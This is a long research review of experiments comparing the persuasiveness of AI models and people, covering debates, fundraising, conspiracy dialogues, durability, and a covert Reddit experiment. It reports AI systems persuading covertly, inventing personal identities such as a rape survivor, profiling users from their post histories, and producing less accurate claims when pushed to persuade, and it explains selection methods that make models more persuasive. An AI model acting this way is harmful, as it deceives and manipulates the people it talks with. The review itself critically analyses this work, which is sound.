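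The human persuaders came from four groups. The first was a random sample of lay people from Prolific. The second had succeeded in a four-round online persuasion tournament that the researchers held to select them. The third was elite debaters who had competed at world-championship level. The fourth was canvassers from a British fundraising firm, with a median experience of about 10,000 conversations. They received the issues a week in advance and earned £140 an hour, plus prizes. The table shows how much more AI changed opinions than each group did.

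| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points on a 0–100 scale |
|---|---|
| Random lay people | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |

Replacing random lay people with elite debaters removed a little under half of AI's lead. This suggests that weak opponents inflate a model's measured advantage, but it also shows that they don't explain all of it. The canvassers were capable persuaders too. They moved opinions 6.9 points more than a neutral chat did, a substantial effect for a short text conversation about politics, but AI's effect was nearly twice as large.

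The debaters may have been less persuasive than AI in the first experiment because they were new to the task. Each had held about five practice conversations beforehand, without learning how persuasive they had been. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore built a coaching tool for the second experiment. It let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have said at key moments, but AI was still more persuasive.

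### Slowing the model down

In the same experiment, the researchers tested a model that had to write at human speed and length. They aimed for 51 words per message and a delay of 92 seconds, which were the elite debaters' averages. The delay was easy to impose, but the length was not, because some models kept exceeding their word target and others kept falling short. So the researchers reset each model's target every day with the formula

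next target = (D − p × M) / (1 − p),

where D is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. Suppose a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations. Its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words, and if it hits that target for the remaining 60%, its overall average will be exactly 51.

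Under these limits, the models only tied with the coached debaters. The models made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation, down from 37 without the limits. Participants also rated the models' arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, but found the slower models more human-like.

This is good evidence that the models' advantage over experts depends on how much they can say in the time available. There is little sign that they argue better per word than a coached debater. A campaign would have no reason to slow its chatbot down, but the tie suggests that models have not found a new way of persuading that people cannot match.

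The chat software may still have exaggerated the difference in speed. Human persuaders could not paste text, and they could not type while waiting for a reply, so they had to write every message from scratch during their own turn. Such rules hardly affect a model. The experiments do not show how much of the gap prepared answers would close.

### Raising money

In the fourth experiment, the researchers let the professionals choose conditions that suited them. The researchers worked with AppcoUK, a canvassing firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen of its canvassers competed with Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves.

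Claude raised the average gift from participants' £1 bonus by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. Claude persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more. Participants rated Claude as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers.

The ratio is much less certain than the fact that Claude won. In the June version of the paper, the figures were 17.2 pence for Claude and 6.4 for the canvassers, a ratio of about 2.7. The interval for the canvassers ran from 0.0 to 12.8, so the ratio could easily be 2 or 10. Claude's lead in pence was far more certain, at 10.8 with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1. The experiment did not test larger or regular donations.

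All of these results come from typed conversations between strangers. This probably hurts canvassers most, because they are used to talking with people and can't read faces or tone of voice in a chat window. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people might be more persuasive by voice, on video or in person, or when the listener already knows and trusts them. They also cite earlier research in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text, and attentive listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. These findings are a reason not to assume that people would do much better against models in speech, but a direct comparison is still needed.

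### Why the average of earlier studies is close to zero

The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, published in *Scientific Reports* in December 2025, seems to conflict with those findings, since the average difference in persuasiveness between models and people was only 0.02 standard deviations.

The seven studies it pooled include the GPT-4 debates and the quiz study. On the same scale, personalized GPT-4's advantage over people is about 0.33 (the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, 1.812, multiplied by √3/π), and Claude's advantage in the quiz is about 0.38. Some of the other comparisons must therefore be at or below zero, and the average is compatible with a real GPT-4 advantage in debates.

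The debate experiment could not have moved the average much either, because it contributed 600 of the 17,422 participants, or 3%. Three of the seven studies, with 40% of the participants, tested GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already dated when the meta-analysis appeared. In four of the seven, which supplied seven of the 12 estimates, participants read a single message and had no conversation. One of these four measured how effective people thought a vaccination message was but did not measure whether it had changed their minds.

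The researchers finished their search on 22 May 2025, so the meta-analysis contains none of the 2026 experiments. Of the 112 distinct papers they found, they excluded 63 after reading titles and abstracts, 38 for unsuitable designs and four because they lacked the necessary statistics. These strict criteria left seven papers, so the remaining comparisons are cleaner but few.

Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the language model, the subject area or the format explained why results differed between studies. None of the three had a statistically significant effect on its own, but together they explained much more of the variation. In that combined analysis, conversations favoured the models by about half a standard deviation more than single messages did.

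The analysis cannot support that conclusion. It estimates six numbers from 12 data points, and the researchers warn that it may be overfitted. None of the studies had the same model both converse and write single messages on the same subject, so the estimate for format depends on assumptions about how models and subjects combine. The analysis also ranks GPT-3 as more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe and a good reason to distrust the rest of it.

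### What explains the disagreements

The best-supported explanations are the skill of the human side and the amount a model can say, because Hackenburg and colleagues varied both while keeping most of the setup the same. More skilled opponents cut AI's lead by almost half, and limiting the AI's speed and length eliminated its lead over coached debaters. The second finding may also explain why studies of single messages tend to favour models less, since a model's speed gives it no advantage when the person has had time to write a text of similar length.

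The GPT-4 debates do not fully fit this explanation, since GPT-4 wrote less than its opponents and was still more persuasive when it had personal facts about them. The humans' time limits, the personal facts and chance may all have contributed to that advantage.

In the quiz study, Claude's lead over human persuaders was larger when both argued for a wrong answer than when both argued for the right one, where people had less room to improve. Most of the other experiments used policy questions with no agreed right answer, so their results need not match the quiz results in either condition.

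The near-tie in the Hebrew study is probably due more to its small groups and yes-or-no measure than to unusually resistant participants. Telling people that they were talking to a bot is a less likely cause, because most people in the debates and the quiz recognized the AI anyway, and earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

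The published comparisons do not show how much of the change since 2023 comes from better models. The later studies generally used newer models, but they also used longer conversations and prompts that researchers had already found to work.

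## What makes the models persuasive and how long the effect lasts

The models' strategy of arguing with facts against the debaters and canvassers came from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Hackenburg and colleagues released that study in July 2025, and *Science* published it later that year. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models, covering 19 models and 707 issues in all.

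"The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI" concluded that models persuade mainly by supplying many factual claims, and that knowing about the listener adds little. The second finding is hard to reconcile with the GPT-4 debates, where the model was clearly more persuasive than people only when it knew six facts about its opponent.

### What each change added

Participants talked with a model for two to ten turns, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues varied the model, its instructions, its training and the information it had about the participant. The table shows how far opinions moved without each change and how many points the change added, on the 0–100 agreement scale.

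| Change | Points added | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Picking the best of several draft replies (open models) | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Picking the best of several draft replies (commercial models) | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Using ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| Using GPT-4o's March 2025 release, not its August 2024 one | 3.50 | 8.6 |
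| Having a conversation with GPT-4o, not reading its 200-word message | 2.94 | 6.1 |
| Having a conversation with GPT-4.5, not reading its 200-word message | 3.60 | 6.9 |

The researchers tried three ways of using personal data. The simplest gave the model the participant's starting score and a written explanation of it. The other two also used nine demographic and political facts, either to train the model or to choose between its replies. Personal data increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), about a twentieth of what the models achieved without it. No method added more than one point.

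The instructions given to the model mattered more. Each conversation used one of eight prompts, chosen at random. With only a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible, the model moved opinions by 8.34 points. With an instruction to use facts and evidence, it moved them by 10.60. Prompts to use moral reframing (presenting a position in terms of the listener's own values) or deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's experiences) did worse than the basic prompt. The researchers caution that these techniques may work better when humans use them, since people may find an AI less empathetic.

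The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o, called a reward model, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This method raised the persuasive effect of a small version of Meta's Llama from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 release of GPT-4o. Many models of that size can run on a laptop, so a company's safeguards on its own chatbot would not stop someone from building a persuader this way. Training open models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance.

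Among models with the same post-training, larger ones were more persuasive, but size is a poor guide to how persuasive a commercial model will be. Among commercial models, whose post-training differs, the estimated gain from ten times more computing power was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The March 2025 GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, although both are probably much larger. Differences between companies have persisted in newer models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

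### Why the GPT-4 debates pointed the other way

In the debates, personal facts raised the odds of agreement by an estimated 49%, with a corrected interval from slightly lower odds to more than double. Comparing this with the larger study's 0.43 points requires an assumption about how widely opinions varied in that study. If the standard deviation was between 15 and 30 points, 0.43 points corresponds to roughly 3% to 5% higher odds. That lies inside the debate study's interval, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other.

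Chance could explain the whole gap. If the true effect in the debates was 4% higher odds, an experiment of that size would produce an estimate of 49% higher odds or more only about one time in twenty. Striking results from small experiments also get more attention, so the best-known estimate is more likely than most to be too high.

Better personal data cannot explain the larger effect in the debates, where GPT-4 received only background facts about participants, such as age. In the larger study, the models received participants' reasons for their opinion on the issue, which should be more useful, and two of the three methods also included background facts.

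The different scales don't explain it either, because the larger study's finer scale should have made a large benefit from personal data easier to see.

The length of the conversations is a more promising explanation, though the evidence from single messages fits it poorly. GPT-4 had only three short turns in the debates, so having personal data in advance might have helped it choose the right argument. In a ten-turn conversation, a model without that data can respond to what the participant says. If this were the main reason, personal data should help most in single messages, where the model gets no replies to respond to. Hackenburg and Margetts found no advantage from tailoring GPT-4's single messages. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no evidence that tailored messages persuaded much better than one generic message.

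The most likely explanation is that personal data helps a little and the debates overstated its benefit, mostly by chance. The larger study also offers a reason to expect a small benefit. Personalization works only to the extent that different people respond to different arguments. If the same argument works best on almost everyone, knowing the listener will rarely change which argument a model chooses.

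Answering someone's actual reasons may still matter a great deal, and it requires no profile of them. In *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026), Hopkins, Costello and colleagues had an AI talk with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. The AI always addressed the specific claim that the participant had described, and in one of two versions it also tailored its arguments to the participant's values. Both versions reduced people's confidence in the claims, but the one tailored to values did not do significantly better.

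### Why facts might be persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues define "information density" as the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. They had GPT-4o count the claims in more than 91,000 conversations, and its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers.

When told to use facts, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Across all the models, the same instruction also made conversations more persuasive. Because prompts were assigned at random, the instruction caused both changes.

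Across all eight prompts, those that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive (correlation 0.77), and each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of opinion change (interval 0.23 to 0.38). Other changes that made models more persuasive, such as newer post-training, also tended to increase the number of claims. The researchers estimate that information density explains 44% of the variation in persuasion across all their conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

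The 0.30 figure is correlational, so it does not show that adding one more claim to a conversation would move the listener by 0.30 points. Nobody randomly varied the number of claims while keeping everything else the same. A model told to use evidence may also write longer messages, sound more confident or stay closer to the topic, and any of these could persuade people. The correlation is also based on only eight prompts, and its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99.

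The researchers estimated that combining the most effective model, prompt, training and use of personal data would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in their average condition. The combination would move people who initially disagreed by about 26 points. As one test of the account, the next table compares the gains they measured with what the extra claims alone would predict at 0.30 points per claim.

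| Comparison | Extra claims | Predicted gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best combination, against the average condition | 16.9 | 5.1 | 6.5 |
| Reward model with open models | 1.15 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Reward model with commercial models, third experiment | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The prediction is fairly good for the best combination, but the reward model's gains were about seven or eight times larger than predicted. The reward model must have been selecting replies for something other than the number of claims, perhaps how well each reply answered the participant. So the number of claims probably explains much of the difference between prompts but only a small part of why selecting replies works.

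A more direct test is to stop the models from using facts. *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* (Petrova, 2025) reports that chatbots in a companion study in *Nature* lost more than half their persuasive effect when they could not use facts and evidence. This is good causal evidence that facts matter, although banning evidence also makes a political conversation unnatural. The later test that held models to human speed and length supports the same conclusion, but it changed the pace and length of the messages as well as the number of claims.

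The pattern also held in newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Hackenburg and colleagues used in their petition experiments. The versions of the AI from which people said they had learned the most also tended to increase support for the petition the most, with a correlation of 0.87 in the first experiment. The correlation with actually signing it was −0.15. Facts seem to explain how models change people's opinions, but not how they get people to act.

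### Persuasive claims were less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims on a scale from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims above 50, the researchers' threshold for counting a claim as accurate.

Accuracy usually fell when persuasiveness rose. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The March 2025 GPT-4o was also about 12.5 points less accurate than the less persuasive August 2024 release. In the most persuasive combination, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

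The evidence mostly suggests that the models did not persuade people by making things up. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims and was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims were not associated with more persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. It seems more likely that a model asked for many facts runs out of accurate ones and starts producing inaccurate ones, which persuade about as well because few people check them during a ten-minute chat.

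False claims matter more when the position itself is false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. Models that were free to lie could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people who heard the case for a conspiracy rated the model as more informative. Telling the models to give only accurate information made them far less effective at promoting conspiracies.

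The two studies are compatible. A model can find plenty of true claims for either side of most policy questions, so inventing false ones adds little. It can find far fewer for a false conspiracy theory, so a rule against lying excludes most of the claims it could use. Requiring accuracy would therefore help guard against false beliefs but would do much less to limit political persuasion.

### How much remains after a month or two

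In their first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after the conversation and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. If a conversation moved someone nine points, about GPT-4o's effect in the comparison with a single message, between three and four points would remain after a month.

Part of the effect of a conversation lasting about nine minutes persisted, but more than half had faded by the follow-up. With only one follow-up, we can't tell how the rest would fade. If the decline continued at the same rate, between 13% and 18% of the original effect would remain after two months. The effect may instead drop quickly at first and then level off.

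Other experiments have also found effects that last for weeks. Walter (2025), *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, found that conversations with an AI reduced polarization by 20 percentage points, with effects that persisted for a month. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days. It found no sign that an AI could make people more confident, even when instructed to. If that holds generally, a campaign would find it easier to weaken the confidence of its opponents' supporters than to strengthen that of its own.

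The best-known evidence for a longer effect comes from a study of conspiracy beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded with evidence tailored to that belief. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still present two months later. The 20% is relative to people's starting belief, so it is not directly comparable with a change of 20 percentage points.

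By mid-June 2026, *Science* had attached an expression of concern to the article, a warning to readers that the journal is looking into a problem. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers investigated after learning that others could not easily reproduce some of the article's exact numbers from the public dataset. They found that the rules for screening out participants differed between the article and the analysis code, and that an error in merging code had added spurious rows to the published data.

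Costello, Pennycook and Rand sent *Science* a corrected analysis built from the raw data, and they report that its results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Costello said that none of the conclusions would change. *Science* was still evaluating the new results when it published the notice, and it does not appear to have announced an outcome since.

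The basic finding is probably sound. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people, and most still reduced belief. It is less clear whether anyone outside the original team has reproduced the two-month effect, which is the relevant result here. Until *Science* finishes its evaluation, the article's exact figures are provisional.

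If the two-month result is right, changes to conspiracy beliefs seem to last longer than changes to political opinions. This may be because a person who learns why a specific claim is false can remember the reason, while someone who hears 25 facts about housing policy will soon forget most of them. People also keep hearing opposing arguments on current political questions. No experiment has compared the two kinds of belief under the same conditions, so this is speculation.

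### When nobody asks to be persuaded

Nearly all of these results come from people whom researchers paid to talk with a model that would steer the conversation towards an argument. Participants in the study of 707 issues could stop after two turns and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average. This suggests that they found the conversations interesting, though they had already set aside the time. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the large effects found in studies have not turned up in real-world politics.

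A field experiment from November 2026 offers the best evidence so far on how persuasive chatbots are in ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

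Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The yes-or-no figures measure how many people switch sides, so they are not comparable to the 8 or 10 points that other studies report on a 0–100 scale of agreement.

The order of the conversations cannot explain much of the gap, although the open conversation came last and its effect presumably had less time to fade. If that effect shrank to 40% of its original size over a month, as GPT-4o's roughly did, it would still be about 0.14 standard deviations, four times the covert chatbot's effect.

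A more likely reason is that people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot they use for other things, so the covert version had few chances to argue. The experiment is therefore good evidence that secretly biasing a general-purpose chatbot on one issue would do little over two months, but weaker evidence about how persuasive a hidden argument is once someone reads it. A company that biased its chatbot on many issues, or for years, might have more effect.

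Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This reasoning is convincing for assistants that people open for their own purposes, but it applies less well to places where people go looking for an argument, such as r/changemyview.

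## How the covert Reddit experiment was run

From November 2024 to March 2025, the Reddit team had models reply to new posts on r/changemyview through accounts that passed as human. A covert persuader on that forum does not have to wait for a particular topic to come up. The researchers believed that asking for consent would have ruined the test, because they wanted to know how people respond when they don't suspect that anyone is trying to influence them.

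The researchers have stayed anonymous and never published a full paper. Most of the evidence about their method comes from their draft report, their preregistered analysis plan, and the notice the forum's moderators posted in April 2025. The draft was public only briefly, but it remains available because Retraction Watch, which published *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), had downloaded a copy.

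### From a new post to an AI reply

The team first filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after December 2023 to answer, because its oldest model's training data ended then. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified these posts with the help of web search. The filter will have removed many posts about current news, so the results may not apply to arguments about unfolding events.

The software then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. It randomized separately within groups of posts with similar topics and reading difficulty, so that no condition would get most of the easy subjects.

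| Condition | What the writing model received | What wrote the drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | A combination of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B |
| Personalized | The post and five inferred traits of its author | The same combination |
| Community-aligned | The post | A copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas |

The generic and personalized conditions differ only in the traits, so comparing them is a fair test of personalization. The community-aligned condition is harder to interpret because it changed both the training and the mix of models, and either could explain a difference in results.

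For posts in the personalized condition, another model read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The prompt, which appears in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, listed clues to look for, such as regional slang, hints of a time zone and mentions of a first job. It also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data. The model could answer "unknown" for any trait.

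Participants in the GPT-4 debates had supplied their own personal details. In the Reddit experiment, the details were guesses that the team could not have checked without contacting the users. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the researchers defended the method by saying that it used only broad demographic traits and protected privacy by working in two steps. Splitting the work kept the posting history away from the model that wrote the reply, but the first model still had to build a profile from that history, which many users would object to.

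The writing model or models produced 16 candidate replies to each post, and another model judged them in a knockout tournament. This took 15 comparisons per post, whereas comparing every pair of drafts would have taken 120, but one bad judgement could eliminate the best draft early. *Can AI Change Your View?* covers 1,061 posts, so the system must have written nearly 17,000 drafts to publish about a thousand replies.

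Because a model chose among drafts, the experiment tested a whole system rather than any one model's typical output. Choosing among drafts made models more persuasive in the study of 707 political issues, but the selecting model there had been trained on real conversations. The Reddit team does not explain in its draft paper which model acted as judge or what criteria it used.

A semi-automated account posted the winning reply after a random delay, drawn from a normal distribution centred on about 15 minutes and limited to between 10 and 180 minutes. The researchers do not explain the delay in the draft, but it presumably made the accounts look less like bots, since few people can read a post and write a 200-word answer within seconds. The delay was still short enough to make the AI one of the first challengers in many discussions, and early challengers on this forum earn more deltas.

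### How many accounts and comments

The team started with 34 accounts. Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, so they could still read the forum but other users could not see their posts. The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that the remaining 13 made about 10 to 15 posts a day. That must be the total for all 13 accounts, because that rate over four months gives 1,200 to 1,800 comments, and the published counts fall in that range. The researchers called this volume negligible on a forum that gets about 7,000 posts a day.

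In the draft, the researchers stress that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments, but they do not mention the shadow bans. Reddit's systems evidently flagged most of the accounts, though possibly for signs of spam and not for the writing. The experiment is therefore better evidence that AI comments can fool readers than that they can get past a platform's defences.

Sources give different counts of the comments posted in the experiment. The Decoder gives 1,783. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses an archive of 1,532 comments by 33 accounts in 1,515 discussions, which the moderators released with Reddit's permission. The archive covers five subreddits, so some of these comments were outside r/changemyview. The experimenters' own count is lower, at 1,061 posts. They wrote their draft while the experiment was still running, and they may have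 left out comments from accounts that Reddit had hidden. They discarded posts that had been deleted, which left 478 for the analysis.

The archive also does not record which condition a comment belonged to or whether Claude, Llama or GPT-4o wrote it, so nobody outside the team can tell whether one model was more persuasive than the others.

### Invented identities and the check for harm

Many of the comments claimed personal experience that no model could have had. In February 2025, in a discussion of sexual violence against men, the account flippitjiBBer posted as a male survivor of statutory rape who had been 15 at the time. Another, genevievestrome, criticized the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces all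 three comments. The CMV Mod Team also listed the personas of a trauma counsellor specializing in abuse and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. The Decoder found an account that argued against a ban on paid surrogacy by claiming to have been a surrogate mother.

The software developer Simon Willison quotes one of the planned prompts on his blog (Willison, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, 2025). The prompt barred the model from lying about facts and real events, but let it "make up a persona and share details about your past experiences". Willison's example is a comment about immigration in which the model invented a Hispanic wife, along with her family's immigration history and voting habits.

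The rule makes an odd distinction, because someone deciding what to think about statutory rape could reasonably give weight to a survivor's account. A made-up survivor therefore misleads that person about the evidence, just as a made-up statistic would.

Invented identities were also common. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 657 of the 1,532 comments (42.9%) claimed a social, professional or experiential identity in the first person. This broad category includes claims to be a political centrist as well as claims to be a veteran. Only 3.9% of comments cited formal credentials. The figures are approximate because a language model labelled the comments, and the researchers checked its labels most thoroughly for a different part of their analysis. The Decoder suggests that the false identities belonged to the personalized condition, but outsiders cannot confirm this without a record of which condition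 each comment came from.

In the draft, the researchers wrote that one of them had reviewed every generated comment to make sure nothing harmful or unethical was published. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) reports that, after the experiment became public, they also said on Reddit that a team member had checked each comment before it was posted and that none advocated harmful positions.

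Their own plan was looser, allowing the review to take place "before or shortly after" a comment appeared, according to a passage the social scientist Kevin Munger quotes in *do not worry about ethical implications*. Reviewers would delete any comment they flagged and drop the post from the study, but the person it addressed might already have read it. The same passage required reviewers to remove any comment that mentioned being AI-generated, so the review also served to keep the experiment secret.

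The prompt allowed invented personas, so a reviewer who followed the plan had little reason to reject the comment written under the false identity of a rape survivor. The researchers seem to have judged a comment's harm by the position it defended, not by the identity claimed in it. Even by that standard, the review failed to stop harmful comments. According to The Decoder, one account argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed. The Atlantic found comments arguing that the conspiracy theory about a controlled demolition on 9/11 had some merit. The moderators quoted another comment that accused members of a religious group of causing the deaths of hundreds of innocent people.

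The forum's rules partly explain how this happened. A direct reply has to challenge the original poster, so a bot replying to someone with a humane view may end up defending a cruel one, though a careful reviewer could have skipped those posts.

### What the ethics committee reviewed

When the researchers finally wrote to the moderators, they said the university's institutional review board, a committee that examines research on people, had approved the study under approval number 24.04.01. The committee seems to have done less than the word "approved" suggests. The Ethics Committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences considered the study in April 2024 as part of a project on using AI to reduce polarization in political discussion. The project contained four studies, and according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, only the Reddit one involved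 AI bots.

The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. A university spokesperson told 404 Media that such recommendations are not legally binding and that researchers are responsible for their own projects. The university told The Atlantic that the committee also has no power to reject a study. The committee's favourable opinion is therefore weak evidence that the study met its standards.

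Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) notes that it is unclear whether the researchers changed anything in response. They might argue that they told people only afterwards because telling them earlier would have spoiled the experiment. They have no similar defence for ignoring the advice on rules. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers admitted breaking that rule. A moderator told Retraction Watch that they had also broken Reddit's rule against deceptive impersonation.

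The committee may not have known exactly what it was assessing. The researchers had told the moderators that a team could submit several studies in one group application before settling the details of each. The moderators thought this was open to abuse. Group applications can save time when the studies are similar and low-risk, but they are a poor fit when one of them uses bots on people who have not agreed to take part.

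According to the moderators, the committee had authorized arguments based on values, and the researchers then switched to personalized and fine-tuned arguments without consulting it. This change was substantial because personalized arguments required the team to profile people from their past comments, whereas an appeal to fairness or loyalty can be written from the post alone.

The moderators say the researchers switched to personalized arguments "during the experiment", but the switch may have happened earlier, because the preregistered plan already included the profiling prompt. If the researchers filed that plan before they began posting, as preregistration requires, they had already decided on personalization and would have had time to go back to the ethics committee.

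### Disclosure, and whose study it was

The researchers first contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, according to Jaidka and Ahmed. They sent a description of the study, a link to the draft and a list of their accounts, and apologized for breaking the rule on AI comments. They also wanted to tell the forum's users about the experiment themselves. One moderator told The Atlantic that the researchers seemed surprised by the hostile reaction. The moderators complained to the university and waited for its answer before posting a notice to users on 26 April, 40 days after the first message.

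At first, everyone involved treated the experiment as a University of Zurich project. The researchers had introduced themselves as members of the university and cited its ethics approval. The university formally warned the principal investigator, and in late April 2025 it told 404 Media that it could not name "the department where the research took place".

The university later gave Swissinfo a different account. It said the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the study only afterward, and that no Zurich researchers or students were working on the project while it ran. By this account, the researchers alone were responsible for the experiment and any publication.

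The two versions of events may be partly compatible. Someone employed in Zurich conceived the study and took it to the ethics committee there, then left before the first comments appeared. But it is still unclear who employed the team members while the Reddit accounts were active, and whether the committee's April 2024 opinion still covered the project after it changed its method and lost its link to the university. If the lead researcher had moved to another institution, that institution might also have needed to review the study.

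The canton of Zurich's data protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, was concerned about the profiling of Reddit users, which may have broken data protection law. But she told Swissinfo that she too did not know whether the university, its faculty or individual researchers had carried out the study, and she had to establish that before deciding whom to investigate.

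## What the Reddit results can and cannot show

The experiment's headline result was that AI comments changed minds far more often than human ones. *Can AI Change Your View?* reports the share of comments that earned a delta in each condition and among ordinary users, and ranks each condition among the forum's individual users.

| Comments | Share earning a delta | 95% interval | Percentile among regular users | Percentile among experts |
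|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized AI | 18.0% | 13% to 25% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12% to 23% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Community-aligned AI | 9.0% | 5% to 14% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2% to 3% | – | – |

These are interim figures from a draft that the researchers never formally published. The University of Zurich told 404 Media that the researchers themselves had decided not to publish. The Atlantic concluded that the accuracy of the researchers' findings would probably never be fully assessed.

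The draft's first percentile comparison, with "all users", includes only people who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. This restriction makes the test harder for the AI. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) analysed a sample of discussions from 2013 to 2015 in which 91.3% of users had no deltas, so almost any success would rank highly if everyone were included. The experts had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. About 2% of them still did better than the personalized AI, which is hard to reconcile with the draft's claim of "surpassing all previously known benchmarks of human persuasiveness".

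The 99th-percentile ranking suggests how an account unconstrained by effort or honesty might fare beside the forum's regulars, but it is weak evidence of who argues better. Munger goes too far in calling the claim "completely meaningless" on the grounds that the comparison ignores truth and effort and that few people will write as much as a model does. It is also unclear whether the researchers counted people's follow-up replies as separate comments. If they did, someone who needed four replies to win one delta would score 25%, while a bot that won with its only reply would score 100%.

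### The comparison with humans

The most serious weakness is that the researchers randomized only the kind of AI comment each post received. They did not assign any posts to human writers or leave any without an AI comment, so the claim that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people relies on a comparison that was not randomized.

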